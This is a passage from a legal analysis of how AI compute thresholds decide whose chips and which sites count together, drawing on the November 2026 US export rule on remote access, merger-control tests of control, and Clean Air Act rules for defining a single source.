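The phrase "to or for" a covered company extends the rule beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to the preamble, it includes access for an outside firm that trains or helps train models for a covered company, or provides models to it. Providing models is the broadest category. A firm in Singapore might use 1,000 H100s to run a model for clients around the world, one of them Chinese. The preamble's wording on providing models gives no method for deciding whether all 1,000 chips count toward the limit or only the share that serves the Chinese client. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that data centres may need to change their contracts to find out what their customers do with the compute.

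A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The new rule goes further in a note to section 744.24(a)(1), under which the supplier is expected to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them, and to be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, a supplier that goes ahead without resolving the problem is presumed to have knowledge. A supplier that ships without a licence must also notify the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require authorisation.

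This presumption gives data centres a commercial reason to collect customer records, because a data centre that cannot describe its customers may find it hard to buy chips. The records make a divided training run easier to detect, but only within one data centre or linked group, because a provider may know nothing about what its customers rent elsewhere.

### Changes of use and the 90-day transition

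The control continues after the chips arrive. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. Whoever has the chips must get that licence, even if they had no part in the original export. A data centre that wants to increase a Chinese customer's access from 700 H100s to 800 therefore needs a licence first. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the control in this way.

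The limit covers present and expected access, but it has no look-back window (a period within which separate acts are added together). A company that rents 1,000 H100s for one week exceeds the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it can do about 36 times as much computing. A company could also stay below the limit by renting 600 chips for one quarter and a different 600 for the next, if the rentals did not overlap.

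Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and says a pending application is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP limit. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) raises the question of what happens to a data centre that applies in time but does not receive a licence. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", which might mean that the data centre could keep running its existing chips but not buy new ones.

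The exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, is also inconsistent. Compute used only for these systems does not trigger the licence requirement if the supplier sends BIS certain information. But Katten found that the preamble elsewhere gives operators serving these systems 90 days before they need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

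Some of this may change. BIS set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as the main issues for industry to raise.

### The 50% test in an older control

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret a control from 2023, section 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in the listed countries. BIS now says this has always covered chips in a data centre where such an entity is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the compute. National Law Review points out that this makes the restriction retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

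Each test covers some rentals that the other misses. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s in a data centre with 600 has access to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the new limit, but it uses 67% of the facility, which meets the older test. If it rents 800 in a data centre with 10,000, it uses only 8% of the facility but exceeds the new limit.

Combining sites can also have opposite effects under the two tests. Suppose a covered company rents 400 of the 500 chips at one site, or 80%. If the operator could add a linked site with another 500 chips and no covered customers, the share would fall to 40%, below the older test's threshold. Operators probably cannot use the definition of linked sites to lower the share, because it belongs to the new section and BIS refers to the capacity of "the data center". But a legislator who writes a limit as a percentage should specify which sites count toward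 the total, because adding sites can loosen the limit.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with several exceptions. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. One exception let suppliers export small quantities without a licence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the allowance was 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year for each ultimate consignee, the final recipient of the goods. That is about 1,700 H100s. A recipient could obtain more chips under a licence or another exception.

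The exception allowed any number of shipments but counted them all toward the same yearly total, so splitting an order into small deliveries gained nothing. However, the total reset each January, so a recipient could have taken its full allowance on 31 December and again on 1 January, giving it nearly 3,400 H100s in two days. Even without such timing, its stock could have grown by about 1,700 chips every year. The November 2026 limit is less than half the yearly allowance. More importantly, it applies to access at any one time and does not reset.

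An allowance for each recipient also leaves open whether affiliates get separate allowances. Mondaq describes the limit as applying to any "individual" consignee, which on its face would give two sister companies one allowance each. Another part of the framework counted the whole corporate group. Approved operators from certain allied countries could place up to 25% of their computing power outside a specified set of countries. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the total was based on the chips owned by the operator "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". The drafters therefore had wording available for counting affiliates together. In this rule, as with the 50% test, a larger total raised the amount that the operator could place outside those countries.

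### The MIRI draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, have drafted a treaty with a much lower limit. It treats any hardware networked to work together as one cluster, and the limit is 16 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the processing power of one H100, so the limit is about 253,000 TPP, one forty-seventh of the November 2026 figure.

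With a limit this low, splitting gains a developer less. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A developer who wanted to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year without exceeding the limit at any site would need about 50 such groups. To train one model, the groups would have to exchange results, so they would be networked to work together and count as one cluster. But the limit also covers many small users. A university department that connects three ordinary servers with eight H100s each has 24 chips and is over the limit.

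The phrase "networked to work together", like the US definition of linked sites, leaves unclear whether the hardware must actually work together or only be able to. If being able to is enough, almost all AI hardware with an internet connection could count as one cluster. If the hardware must actually work together, an inspector needs evidence of what the machines are running.

A 2026 proposal would add a limit on memory. Processing power is a poor measure of how large a model a group of chips can hold, because the model's parameters have to fit in memory. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have the same TPP, but an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141. Sixteen H100s therefore have 1,280 gigabytes in total and sixteen H200s have 2,256, although both groups have the same number of H100-equivalents. A memory limit would matter most for chips that are slow at arithmetic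 but have a lot of memory, since an operator could combine many of them before reaching a limit on processing power. Drafters would still face the aggregation problem of deciding which machines' memory to add together.

### How the three designs treat splitting

| Question | November 2026 rule | AI Diffusion Rule's exception | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much? | More than 12,000,000 TPP (758 H100s) | 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | 16 H100-equivalents |
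| Whose compute? | Compute that covered companies can use, possibly combined | Chips delivered to one final recipient | Any owner's or user's |
| Which places? | One data centre or several linked ones | No test based on sites | Wherever hardware works together |
| What period? | Access at one time | Calendar year | Capacity at one time |
| Does the reason for splitting matter? | No, though BIS can require a licence by notice | No | No |

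The knowledge standard in the November 2026 rule concerns the restricted use of the chips, so an operator's reasons for having several sites do not affect the total. BIS can still respond to arrangements that the definition misses by informing a company that it needs a licence for specified items because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up in the restricted use. This works much like an anti-avoidance clause, but BIS has to find the arrangement first, and a company has no formula for predicting when it will receive a notice.

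## Whose compute is added together: control tests from merger law

The US export rule of November 2026 leaves it unclear whether two subsidiaries of one parent share a single compute limit. Merger law settled a very similar question decades ago by measuring the whole group. Companies must notify the authorities before a large acquisition, and what counts as large depends on the acquisition's value and the size of the parties. If only the company that signed the contract counted, a group with billions in assets could avoid notification by buying a competitor through a new subsidiary with an empty balance sheet, or by having five subsidiaries each buy a fifth of it.

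In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait while the agencies decide whether to object, because a completed merger is hard to undo. The minimum deal size rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Covington's *FTC Announces 2026 Update of Jurisdictional and Fee Thresholds* (2026). Above that figure, small parties may still be exempt until the deal reaches $535.5 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026). Between the two thresholds, whether the parties have to file can depend on the size of the buyer's group.

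### The US test: an ultimate parent and a line at 50%

The HSR rules measure a "person", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (section 801.1) describe as an ultimate parent entity plus everything it controls, directly or indirectly. The ultimate parent is an entity that no other entity controls. It can be a human being, so if one investor controls two otherwise separate companies, the investor and both companies are a single person. One entity controls another if it meets any of these conditions:

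- it holds at least 50% of the voting shares;
- in a partnership or other unincorporated business, it has a right to at least 50% of the profits, or of the assets if the business is dissolved;
- it has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors.

Control passes down a chain of entities without being diluted. In one of the official examples, A is entitled to half the profits of two partnerships, B and C, each of which is entitled to a third of the profits of another partnership, E. Because A controls B and C, the rules credit it with their full two-thirds share of E's profits, so A controls E as well. A compute rule that multiplied the percentages would count only the third of E's profits that A ends up with, and would miss A's control of E.

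Because exactly 50% is enough for control, two companies can control the same joint venture. Suppose companies A and B each own 60,000 H100s, and their 50-50 joint venture owns another 60,000. Both control the venture, so each has a total of 120,000 chips, which is above the roughly 101,000 that would have met the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Counting the venture's chips twice would distort national statistics, but it does no harm in deciding who must report.

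Now suppose that A and B hold 49% each and an outsider holds the remaining 2%. If neither A nor B can appoint half the directors, nobody controls the venture. The same 180,000 chips then belong to three separate persons with 60,000 each, all below the threshold. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it also lets companies work out exactly how large a stake they can hold without having their chips added to the venture's.

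Another gap in the HSR definition matters more for AI than for most mergers. The definition excludes foreign states from the term "entity", so two companies controlled by the same state count as separate persons unless another company controls both. A compute rule meant to measure how much compute a government can use would have to drop that exclusion.

### Earlier purchases and avoidance devices

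A buyer could also try to stay under the threshold by making several small purchases. Section 801.13 of the rules, reproduced in LegalFix's *Aggregation of voting securities, assets and non-corporate interests*, treats shares and assets differently. When a company buys voting shares, it generally counts all the shares in the target that it will hold afterwards, however long ago it bought the earlier ones. When it buys assets, it counts earlier deals with the same seller only from the previous 180 days, and only those that were not subject to HSR filing. The buyer must also still hold the assets, or the agreement must still be pending. At the 2026 threshold, two $70 million asset purchases from the same seller 90 days apart would count together as $140 million and require a filing.

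The method for shares suits cluster thresholds better, because these thresholds concern the capacity an operator has at a given moment. If an operator installs 60,000 H100s in January and 60,000 more in September, it has 120,000 in September. A rule that counts everything the operator holds would count all 120,000, while one that looks back 180 days from September would count only the second 60,000.

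Some divided purchases escape section 801.13. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) gives the example of a chain of 20 hardware stores, each a separate company. The buyer and seller sign five contracts for four stores each, at $12 million a contract, and complete them on five successive days. The total is $60 million, above the basic threshold of $50 million before inflation adjustments. The usual rule does not add the sales together because each group of stores has left the seller's control by the time of the next sale. The FTC confirms in a summary that a buyer never adds controlling interests it acquired earlier from the same seller.

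The remedy is Section 801.90, an anti-avoidance clause. Under it, the authorities disregard any transaction or device that the parties used to avoid the filing duty and apply the rules to the substance of the deal. The hardware stores then count as one purchase.

FTC staff wrote in a blog post that they identify such a purpose by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. A structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to the filing is not an avoidance device, even if it also delays the filing. By the same reasoning, a company that builds three data centres because no single grid connection is large enough is not engaged in avoidance, since it chose that structure to get enough electricity.

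Intent alone is not enough either. FTC staff say that a buyer who deliberately keeps a share purchase below the threshold commits no violation, because the substance of the deal is a small purchase. A compute rule could make the same distinction. It could let a developer avoid reporting by buying 100,000 H100s instead of 120,000, because that developer has fewer chips, but disregard the split when a developer puts 120,000 chips into three shell companies, because that developer still has all of them.

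Lawyers dispute how far the clause goes. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, argues that the FTC's single question is too simple. Its example is a company set up with two 49% owners and an outsider holding 2% in order to avoid a filing. It concludes that this structure is lawful as long as the owners have no plan to take over the 2% later. This is a law firm's view of where its clients stand, and the cases it cites all settled without a court ruling on the point. If the firm is right, section 801.90 would not apply to the joint venture with 60,000 chips.

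The settlements concern cruder arrangements from the late 1980s, in which several investors had an investment bank buy shares in a target company for them. Options let the investor buy the shares from the bank later, or let the bank sell them to the investor. Neither party controlled the other, so the rules, read literally, did not count their holdings together. The FTC argued that the bank was the investor's agent. Donald Trump, then a businessman, agreed to pay $750,000 to settle one of these cases.

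In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, bought $14.8 million of shares in the American company Koppers, just under the $15 million filing threshold then in force. At the same time it formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner had 50%, so the partnership had no ultimate parent. The partnership then bought more Koppers shares without a filing. Beazer eventually bought out the institutions under options agreed in advance. According to HSF Kramer, Beazer paid $760,000 to settle in 1992. The pre-arranged buyout distinguishes Beazer's partnership from the 49% structure that HSF Kramer defends. An authority would need to see the private agreements between the owners to find such a buyout.

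### The EU test: decisive influence

The EU Merger Regulation sets no minimum shareholding for control. Competition Policy International defines control under the regulation as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business, whether through shares, assets, contracts or any other means. Whether a party has control depends on the law and facts of each case. The US rules for reviewing foreign investment similarly define control as power "whether or not exercised", including power that comes from a "dominant minority" of the votes (Code of Federal Regulations, *Control*, section 800.208).

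A test of influence covers cases that a 50% line misses. A shareholder with 35% can have decisive influence if the other shares are so widely scattered that 35% regularly wins the vote. An investor with a smaller stake may share control if it can veto the budget or the choice of senior managers. A and B, the two 49% owners of the joint venture, would both have control if each could veto its budget or strategy. Without vetoes they might not, because either could outvote the other with the help of the outsider's 2%. Small changes to the percentages would not matter as long as both kept their vetoes.

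A decisive influence test is less certain than a 50% ownership test. Anyone with access to the share register can check a 50% holding in minutes. To assess decisive influence, a lawyer has to read shareholder agreements and find out who attended past meetings and how they voted, and two careful lawyers may still disagree. Merger parties can tolerate this uncertainty because they make few large deals and can consult the European Commission before they notify one. An operator under a cluster threshold would have to reassess its position whenever it, or a company it had invested in, installed more chips.

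The regulation limits the softer test, decisive influence, to deciding whether a deal is a "concentration", the EU term for a merger or acquisition of control. Whether the deal is large enough to notify depends mainly on turnover. Under the main threshold, the companies must together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two must each have more than €250 million in the EU. Article 5(4) adds up the turnover of a company, its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries, using a more mechanical list of links: ownership of more than half the capital or assets, power over more than half the votes, power to appoint more than half the board, and the right to manage the company's affairs. Establishing the right to manage still takes some judgement, but the other links are matters of record.

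EU practice also differs from US law in dividing a joint venture's turnover equally among the companies that jointly control it. Applied to chips, this would give A and B 90,000 each (60,000 of their own plus 30,000 from the venture), so neither would reach 101,000. Dividing avoids double counting, but it suits a measure of economic size better than a measure of capability. If both parents can use the venture's whole cluster for a training run, the US method better reflects what each can do.

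Under Article 5(2), two or more purchases of parts of a business between the same parties within two years count as one concentration, arising on the date of the last. The authority does not have to prove a purpose. The five sales of hardware stores would count together automatically in the EU, whereas in the US they would do so only under the anti-avoidance clause. A company that bought one data centre business from a seller in March 2025 and another from the same seller in January 2027 would also have to add the two together, even if it had not planned the second purchase when it made the first.

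If a legislator copied the same-parties condition into a compute rule, developers could avoid the rule by using several suppliers. A developer who buys or rents 40,000 chips from each of three unrelated suppliers has made three transactions with different parties, so the rule would not add them together. A compute rule would need to combine everything that one buyer's group acquires within the period, whoever the suppliers are.

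### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

In 2019, US and European authorities penalised the same divided acquisition on different legal grounds. The Japanese company Toshiba, under financial pressure after accounting irregularities, had agreed in March 2016 to sell its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon. Toshiba needed to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on 31 March. HSF Kramer notes that the companies could not have filed and received US clearance by then.

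The parties therefore separated the voting rights from most of the subsidiary's value. Toshiba divided its interest in the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary voting shares. MS Holding, a new special-purpose company, bought all the voting shares for $900, according to the FTC. Canon paid roughly $6 billion for the non-voting share and the options. Neither purchase required a US filing on its own, because MS Holding's was so small and Canon's gave it no right to vote.

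Canon then notified the European Commission of the acquisition on 12 August 2016 and received unconditional clearance on 19 September, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission fines Canon EUR 28 million for Gun Jumping*. In December, after US clearance, Canon exercised its options and took control. Toshiba Medical Systems bought back the voting shares from MS Holding at a price fixed in advance.

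Under the 50% test alone, MS Holding controlled the subsidiary from March to December, because it held every vote. The US agencies looked instead at who stood to gain or lose. MS Holding would receive the same fixed sum however the business performed, while Canon bore all the risk, so the agencies alleged that Canon had been the beneficial owner since March. They relied on section 801.90 to disregard the interim buyer. On 10 June 2019 they sued Canon and Toshiba and settled the same day. Each company paid $2.5 million and agreed to set up a compliance programme. Toshiba had wanted to avoid bankruptcy, but the agencies did not accept this as a defence. FTC staff wrote that the motive may have been legitimate, but that the benefit came directly from delaying the filing.

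On 27 June 2019, the European Commission fined Canon €28 million without needing an anti-avoidance clause. The Commission's *Case M.8179* (2019) lists the two grounds as failing to notify a concentration and implementing it too early. Canon pointed out in *Regarding the decision to impose a fine by the European Commission* (2019) that the acquisition itself remained valid.

Canon challenged the fine, and the General Court of the European Union dismissed the action on 18 May 2022 (*The General Court dismisses the action brought by Canon*, 2022). The court's central finding, quoted by the Luxembourg news site Delano, was that the Commission had been right to treat the interim transaction as "a partial implementation of the concentration". On that reasoning, MS Holding's purchase and Canon's later exercise of its options were two steps of one acquisition, and Canon had carried out the first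 step before it had permission.

Both methods would work on a cluster that a developer places with a nominee. An authority could disregard a shell company that bears no risk on the 40,000 chips it owns, or it could treat the shell's purchase as the first step of the developer's own purchase. But the penalties in the merger case came more than three years after the interim sale, and the US and EU payments together were about $37 million, or 0.6% of the price. The agencies had at least cleared the merger by then, whereas a developer who hid a cluster for three years could finish several training runs before anyone penalised it.

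The FTC has since tried to act earlier. In November 2025 it wrote to the drug companies Novo Nordisk and Metsera about a proposed deal in which Novo Nordisk would pay $6 billion before filing. The FTC warned against "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". Pfizer bought Metsera instead, so no court examined the structure.

### Control tests in AI-related law

California's SB 53 uses a control test to identify its largest developers, because the $500 million revenue limit for its heavier duties includes affiliates' revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a sister company with $250 million would therefore exceed the limit together. The law defines affiliates by control but sets no percentage for it.

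Leaving control undefined makes it unclear whether an AI company's large minority investors are its affiliates. Suppose a developer has revenue of $350 million, and an investor with revenue of $10 billion owns 30% of it and can veto its budget. Under a 50% test, the investor is not an affiliate and the developer is below the limit. Under a test like the EU's, the investor could well be an affiliate, and Steptoe has suggested that major investors could be.

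The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule sets a precise ownership percentage, which SB 53 does not. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that suppliers may not sell to without a licence. The restrictions used to exclude subsidiaries that were not themselves listed, but on 30 September 2025 BIS extended them to any foreign company that listed parties own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. Stakes count "individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so a company is covered if one listed party owns 30% of it and another owns 20%, even if the two are unrelated. This is stricter than the HSR test, which would add the two stakes only if they belonged to the same person. A partnership like Beazer's would be covered if all three partners were on the list.

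The rule is narrower in other respects. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that it depends on ownership, not control, so a company is not covered just because a listed party holds 49% of its shares and most of its board seats. The rule also doesn't cover US companies. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* says that a supplier who knows a listed party owns part of a foreign company, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

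The Affiliates Rule was not in force in late 2026. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. In November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) adds that BIS has not changed the rule's content and that the requirements will return after the suspension unless BIS acts again. National Law Review gives 10 January as the effective date, but if the suspension runs through that day, the rule would first apply on 11 January.

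The Affiliates Rule also serves a different purpose from HSR aggregation. It adds up owners' stakes, not what their companies possess, to decide whether a restriction on the owners extends to a company. Two subsidiaries of a listed parent would both need licences for their chips, but the 50% test does not combine those chips into one total. A cluster threshold therefore needs a separate provision stating that everything within a group counts together.

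### Where control tests fail for clusters

Control tests work well when one company divides its own chips among its subsidiaries. If three wholly owned companies with the same ultimate parent have 40,000 H100s each, the total is 120,000, whether the chips are in one hall or three. The authority can check this from share registers and company accounts without examining the machines. US rules on air-pollution permits similarly use common control, but combine it with a test of location.

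The tests are much less informative about leased clusters. If chips are counted by ownership, a developer that rents all its chips from unrelated cloud companies has a total of zero. Conversely, a cloud company that rents out 500,000 chips in small lots to thousands of customers is far above the threshold, even if no customer can train a large model. Counting by ownership may be acceptable for a duty to report where chips are, but it is a poor basis for duties aimed at whoever trains the model.

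Merger law's concept of beneficial ownership can help identify the owner of the chips in some leases. Under section 801.1, when a stockbroker has a client's shares in its own name, the client "holds" them. By the reasoning in Canon's case, a developer might be the true owner of a cluster if it has paid nearly the full price in advance, bears any fall in the chips' value and has an option to take them over for a nominal sum. This question can arise when a special-purpose entity owns a data centre. In an ordinary rental, though, the provider bears the risk that the chips will lose value and can rent them to someone else when the contract ends. The provider is then the owner in substance as well as form, so an anti-avoidance clause would not treat the developer as the owner.

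A deal between two AI chip companies showed the same weakness in merger law itself. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired many of its key employees. HSF Kramer reports that the companies apparently made no HSR filing. The FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested in March 2026 that the deal might be an avoidance device. HSF Kramer disagrees because Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but the firm accepts that the answer could change if a licence were exclusive in practice. Either way, Nvidia obtained the use of Groq's technology without buying it, so a rule that counts only what a company owns did not cover the deal.

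Merger filings will not show an authority where most chips go either. Section 802.1 of the HSR rules exempts purchases of new goods unless they are part of the purchase of a whole operating business. So a company can buy 100,000 new GPUs from a manufacturer, for many times the $133.9 million filing threshold, without notifying the FTC.

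## Which places are added together: site tests from emissions and energy law

Air-pollution authorities have to decide whether two buildings are one place, which merger authorities never do because merger law adds up what a company controls wherever it is. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit more than a set number of tons of a pollutant in a year is a "major source", and its operator has heavier duties. An operator therefore gains if an authority counts one plant as several. Courts and regulators have argued since the 1970s about where a plant ends, and the argument now extends to data centres that generate their own electricity.

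The Act's New Source Review programme requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source or makes a change that significantly raises emissions. Title V requires a separate operating permit. A major-source construction permit comes with the best available pollution controls, monitoring and public hearings, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*. Minor-source permits are quicker to get, and S&P Global reports that data centres and their energy providers often rely on them.

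The thresholds vary with the programme and the local air quality. Compute Law Blog gives 250 tons a year for new plants in industries without a lower threshold of their own, and 100 tons for a Title V permit. Areas that fail air-quality standards have lower thresholds for new plants, down to 50 tons of nitrogen oxides where ozone pollution is serious. Under a 100-ton threshold, a company's two engine halls that could each emit 90 tons would be minor sources unless they counted as one plant, which would be a major source.

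### The three-part test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a single source in 40 CFR 52.21(b)(6) and several parallel regulations. The definition, as it appears in the Federal Register's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016), joins polluting activities that meet all three of these conditions:

- they belong to the same industrial group;
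- they are on contiguous or adjacent properties;
- they are under the control of the same person, or of persons under common control.

Activities are in the same industrial group if they share the first two digits of a government industry code, as in the state version of the test, Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Building, Structure, Facility, or Installation*. EPA (2018) explained in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator that a support facility takes the code of the plant it supports. A gas plant that exists to run a data centre can therefore be in the data centre's group, even though electricity generation and data processing have different codes.

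Section 112 of the Act has a separate test for hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. It combines sources "within a contiguous area and under common control", regardless of industry. Its thresholds are 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant or 25 tons a year of any combination. Two neighbouring businesses in different industries with the same owner could therefore count as one major source of formaldehyde but two minor sources of nitrogen oxides.

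### Counting what a plant could emit

Authorities compare a plant's "potential to emit" with the thresholds. This is the amount it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. A limit on hours, fuel or output lowers that figure only if the limit is enforceable. For emergency generators, which nobody expects to run all year, EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* gives 500 hours a year as a suitable default.

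A generator's calculated emissions depend heavily on how many hours it is assumed to run. *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), from Virginia's environmental regulator, DEQ, lists a common type of diesel generator at 18 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt, which would be 45 pounds for each hour a 2.5-megawatt unit runs. Its sample schedule for testing and maintenance allows each generator 33 hours a year.

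| Hours counted per year | Nitrogen oxides per generator | Generators that fit under 100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (all year) | 197 tons | 0 |
| 500 (EPA's default) | 11.25 tons | 8 |
| 33 (an enforceable limit) | 0.74 tons | 134 |

A real permit would also have to allow hours for running the generators during power cuts. Even so, an operator can keep a large set of generators below the threshold without splitting it up, by accepting a limit that inspectors can check. EPA guidance from 1989 calls for limits on operation or production because a bare promise to emit less than 100 tons is hard to verify.

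### When two properties are adjacent

In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. told EPA to combine industrial activities based on factors such as proximity and ownership. The combined group still had to fit the ordinary meaning of a building, structure, facility or installation. EPA wrote the three-part test the following year to approximate what it called the "common sense notion of a plant".

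Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, a memorandum from EPA's air office, wrote that EPA had considered a further condition in 1980 about how far activities depend on each other. EPA rejected it because it expected "numerous, fine-grained analyses", and used the industry code as a proxy instead. EPA also declined to set a specific distance, though it did not intend to combine sites many miles apart just because they were on the same pipeline.

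Officials soon began considering functional dependence again when deciding whether sites were "adjacent". In 1981 EPA treated two General Motors operations a mile apart as one source because they shared a production line and were connected by a dedicated railway.

*Summit Petroleum v. EPA* tested the limits of this reasoning. Summit owned a gas-processing plant and wells spread over about 43 square miles (Sixth Circuit, *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA*, 2012). The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of "Adjacent"*). The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, and each well or flare could emit less (Justia, *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency*, 2012). Summit therefore had a major source only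 if these emissions were added together.

EPA treated the wells and the plant as one site, relying partly on how they worked together. The appeals court set the decision aside by two votes to one. It held that "adjacent" refers only to physical proximity, so a working relationship cannot make distant properties adjacent. It sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough. EPA tried to apply the ruling only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, until another court found in 2014 that this broke EPA's own regulations on national consistency.

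In 2016 EPA gave the oil and gas industry its own definition, under which separate sites are adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. EPA added the equipment condition because unrelated wells often stand close together, and distance alone would have joined too many of them. Functional dependence had the opposite effect in the General Motors case, where it joined sites that might have counted as separate under a distance test. A rule-writer who adds a functional test to a distance test has to choose whether it will join more sites or fewer.

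For every other industry, Idsal made proximity the only test of adjacency. Properties that do not touch count as adjacent only if they are nearby or neighbouring, with some allowance for a gap such as a right of way. She set no fixed distance, and states with approved programmes may interpret "adjacent" differently. The memorandum also discouraged operators from seeking separate treatment for activities they had earlier counted as one source so that a cut in one place could offset an increase in another.

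Virginia, where data centres are densely concentrated, has set the distances that EPA left out. Its regulator generally treats data centres with a common owner as adjacent if their property boundaries are less than an eighth of a mile apart, and as separate at a quarter of a mile or more. It decides cases in between individually. A company can therefore have many separate sources in one county. According to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns on the issue, Amazon's minor-source permits in Northern Virginia allow its backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026)). That is 42 times the 100-ton threshold that applies in most of the area. The figure shows how large a regional total can be when a site test treats each source separately, though it is not evidence that Amazon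 divided any plant to avoid a permit.

### Control over the decisions that matter

Common control was similarly hard to determine. EPA used to weigh many factors, including shared staff, shared equipment and whether one business depended on the other. It adopted a narrower approach in a 2018 letter about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned a plant next to a Pennsylvania landfill to turn the landfill's gas into pipeline-quality fuel. The properties touched and the businesses had the same industry code, so whether to count them as one site depended on control. Neither company owned any of the other, but the landfill expected to send its gas to Meadowbrook, which would at first have no other supplier. EPA found that its precedents could support either answer.

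Under the new reading, one company controls another only if it can dictate, not merely influence, decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply to the other company or whether it complies with them. The landfill kept flares that could burn all its gas, so it could comply without Meadowbrook, and Meadowbrook was free to buy gas elsewhere. Even a company that has to process everything its supplier produces remains independent if it decides how to run its equipment and whether to expand. EPA mainly argued that treating the two sites as one source would be unfair, because a landfill manager would have had to certify, at the risk of criminal liability, that a plant he could not inspect was obeying the law.

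The narrower reading makes it easier to split a plant among companies. Morrison (2018) predicted that joint ventures, partnerships and "sister" operations could count as separate sources and avoid major-source duties. This seems right for a plant divided between unrelated partners, but may go too far for sister companies, since EPA still lists common ownership and parent-subsidiary relationships among the forms of control. EPA wrote that nobody should use its approach to "artificially separate" a source, but the letter contains no test for whether someone has done so.

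### Expansions built in stages

A company can also split the expansion of a single plant into smaller projects. At an existing major source, New Source Review applies to a change that adds a "significant" amount of pollution, which for nitrogen oxides is 40 tons a year. Two additions of 30 tons each would escape review if the authority judged them separately.

EPA wrote its project aggregation policy in 2009 and brought it into effect in 2018, after a long reconsideration. Under the policy, an authority adds changes to a plant together if they are "substantially related", meaning that they depend on each other technically or economically. Happening at the same time or serving the plant's general purpose is not enough. EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, though evidence such as a single investment plan can rebut the presumption.

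Virginia's regulator applies a five-year period in its own minor-source programme. It notes that data centre developers routinely build in phases and advises them to stay below the major-source thresholds at every stage. A cluster threshold already counts chips installed earlier, so a compute rule would need a test of related changes only if it were limited to new construction or expansions.

### A distance rule with fixed outer limits

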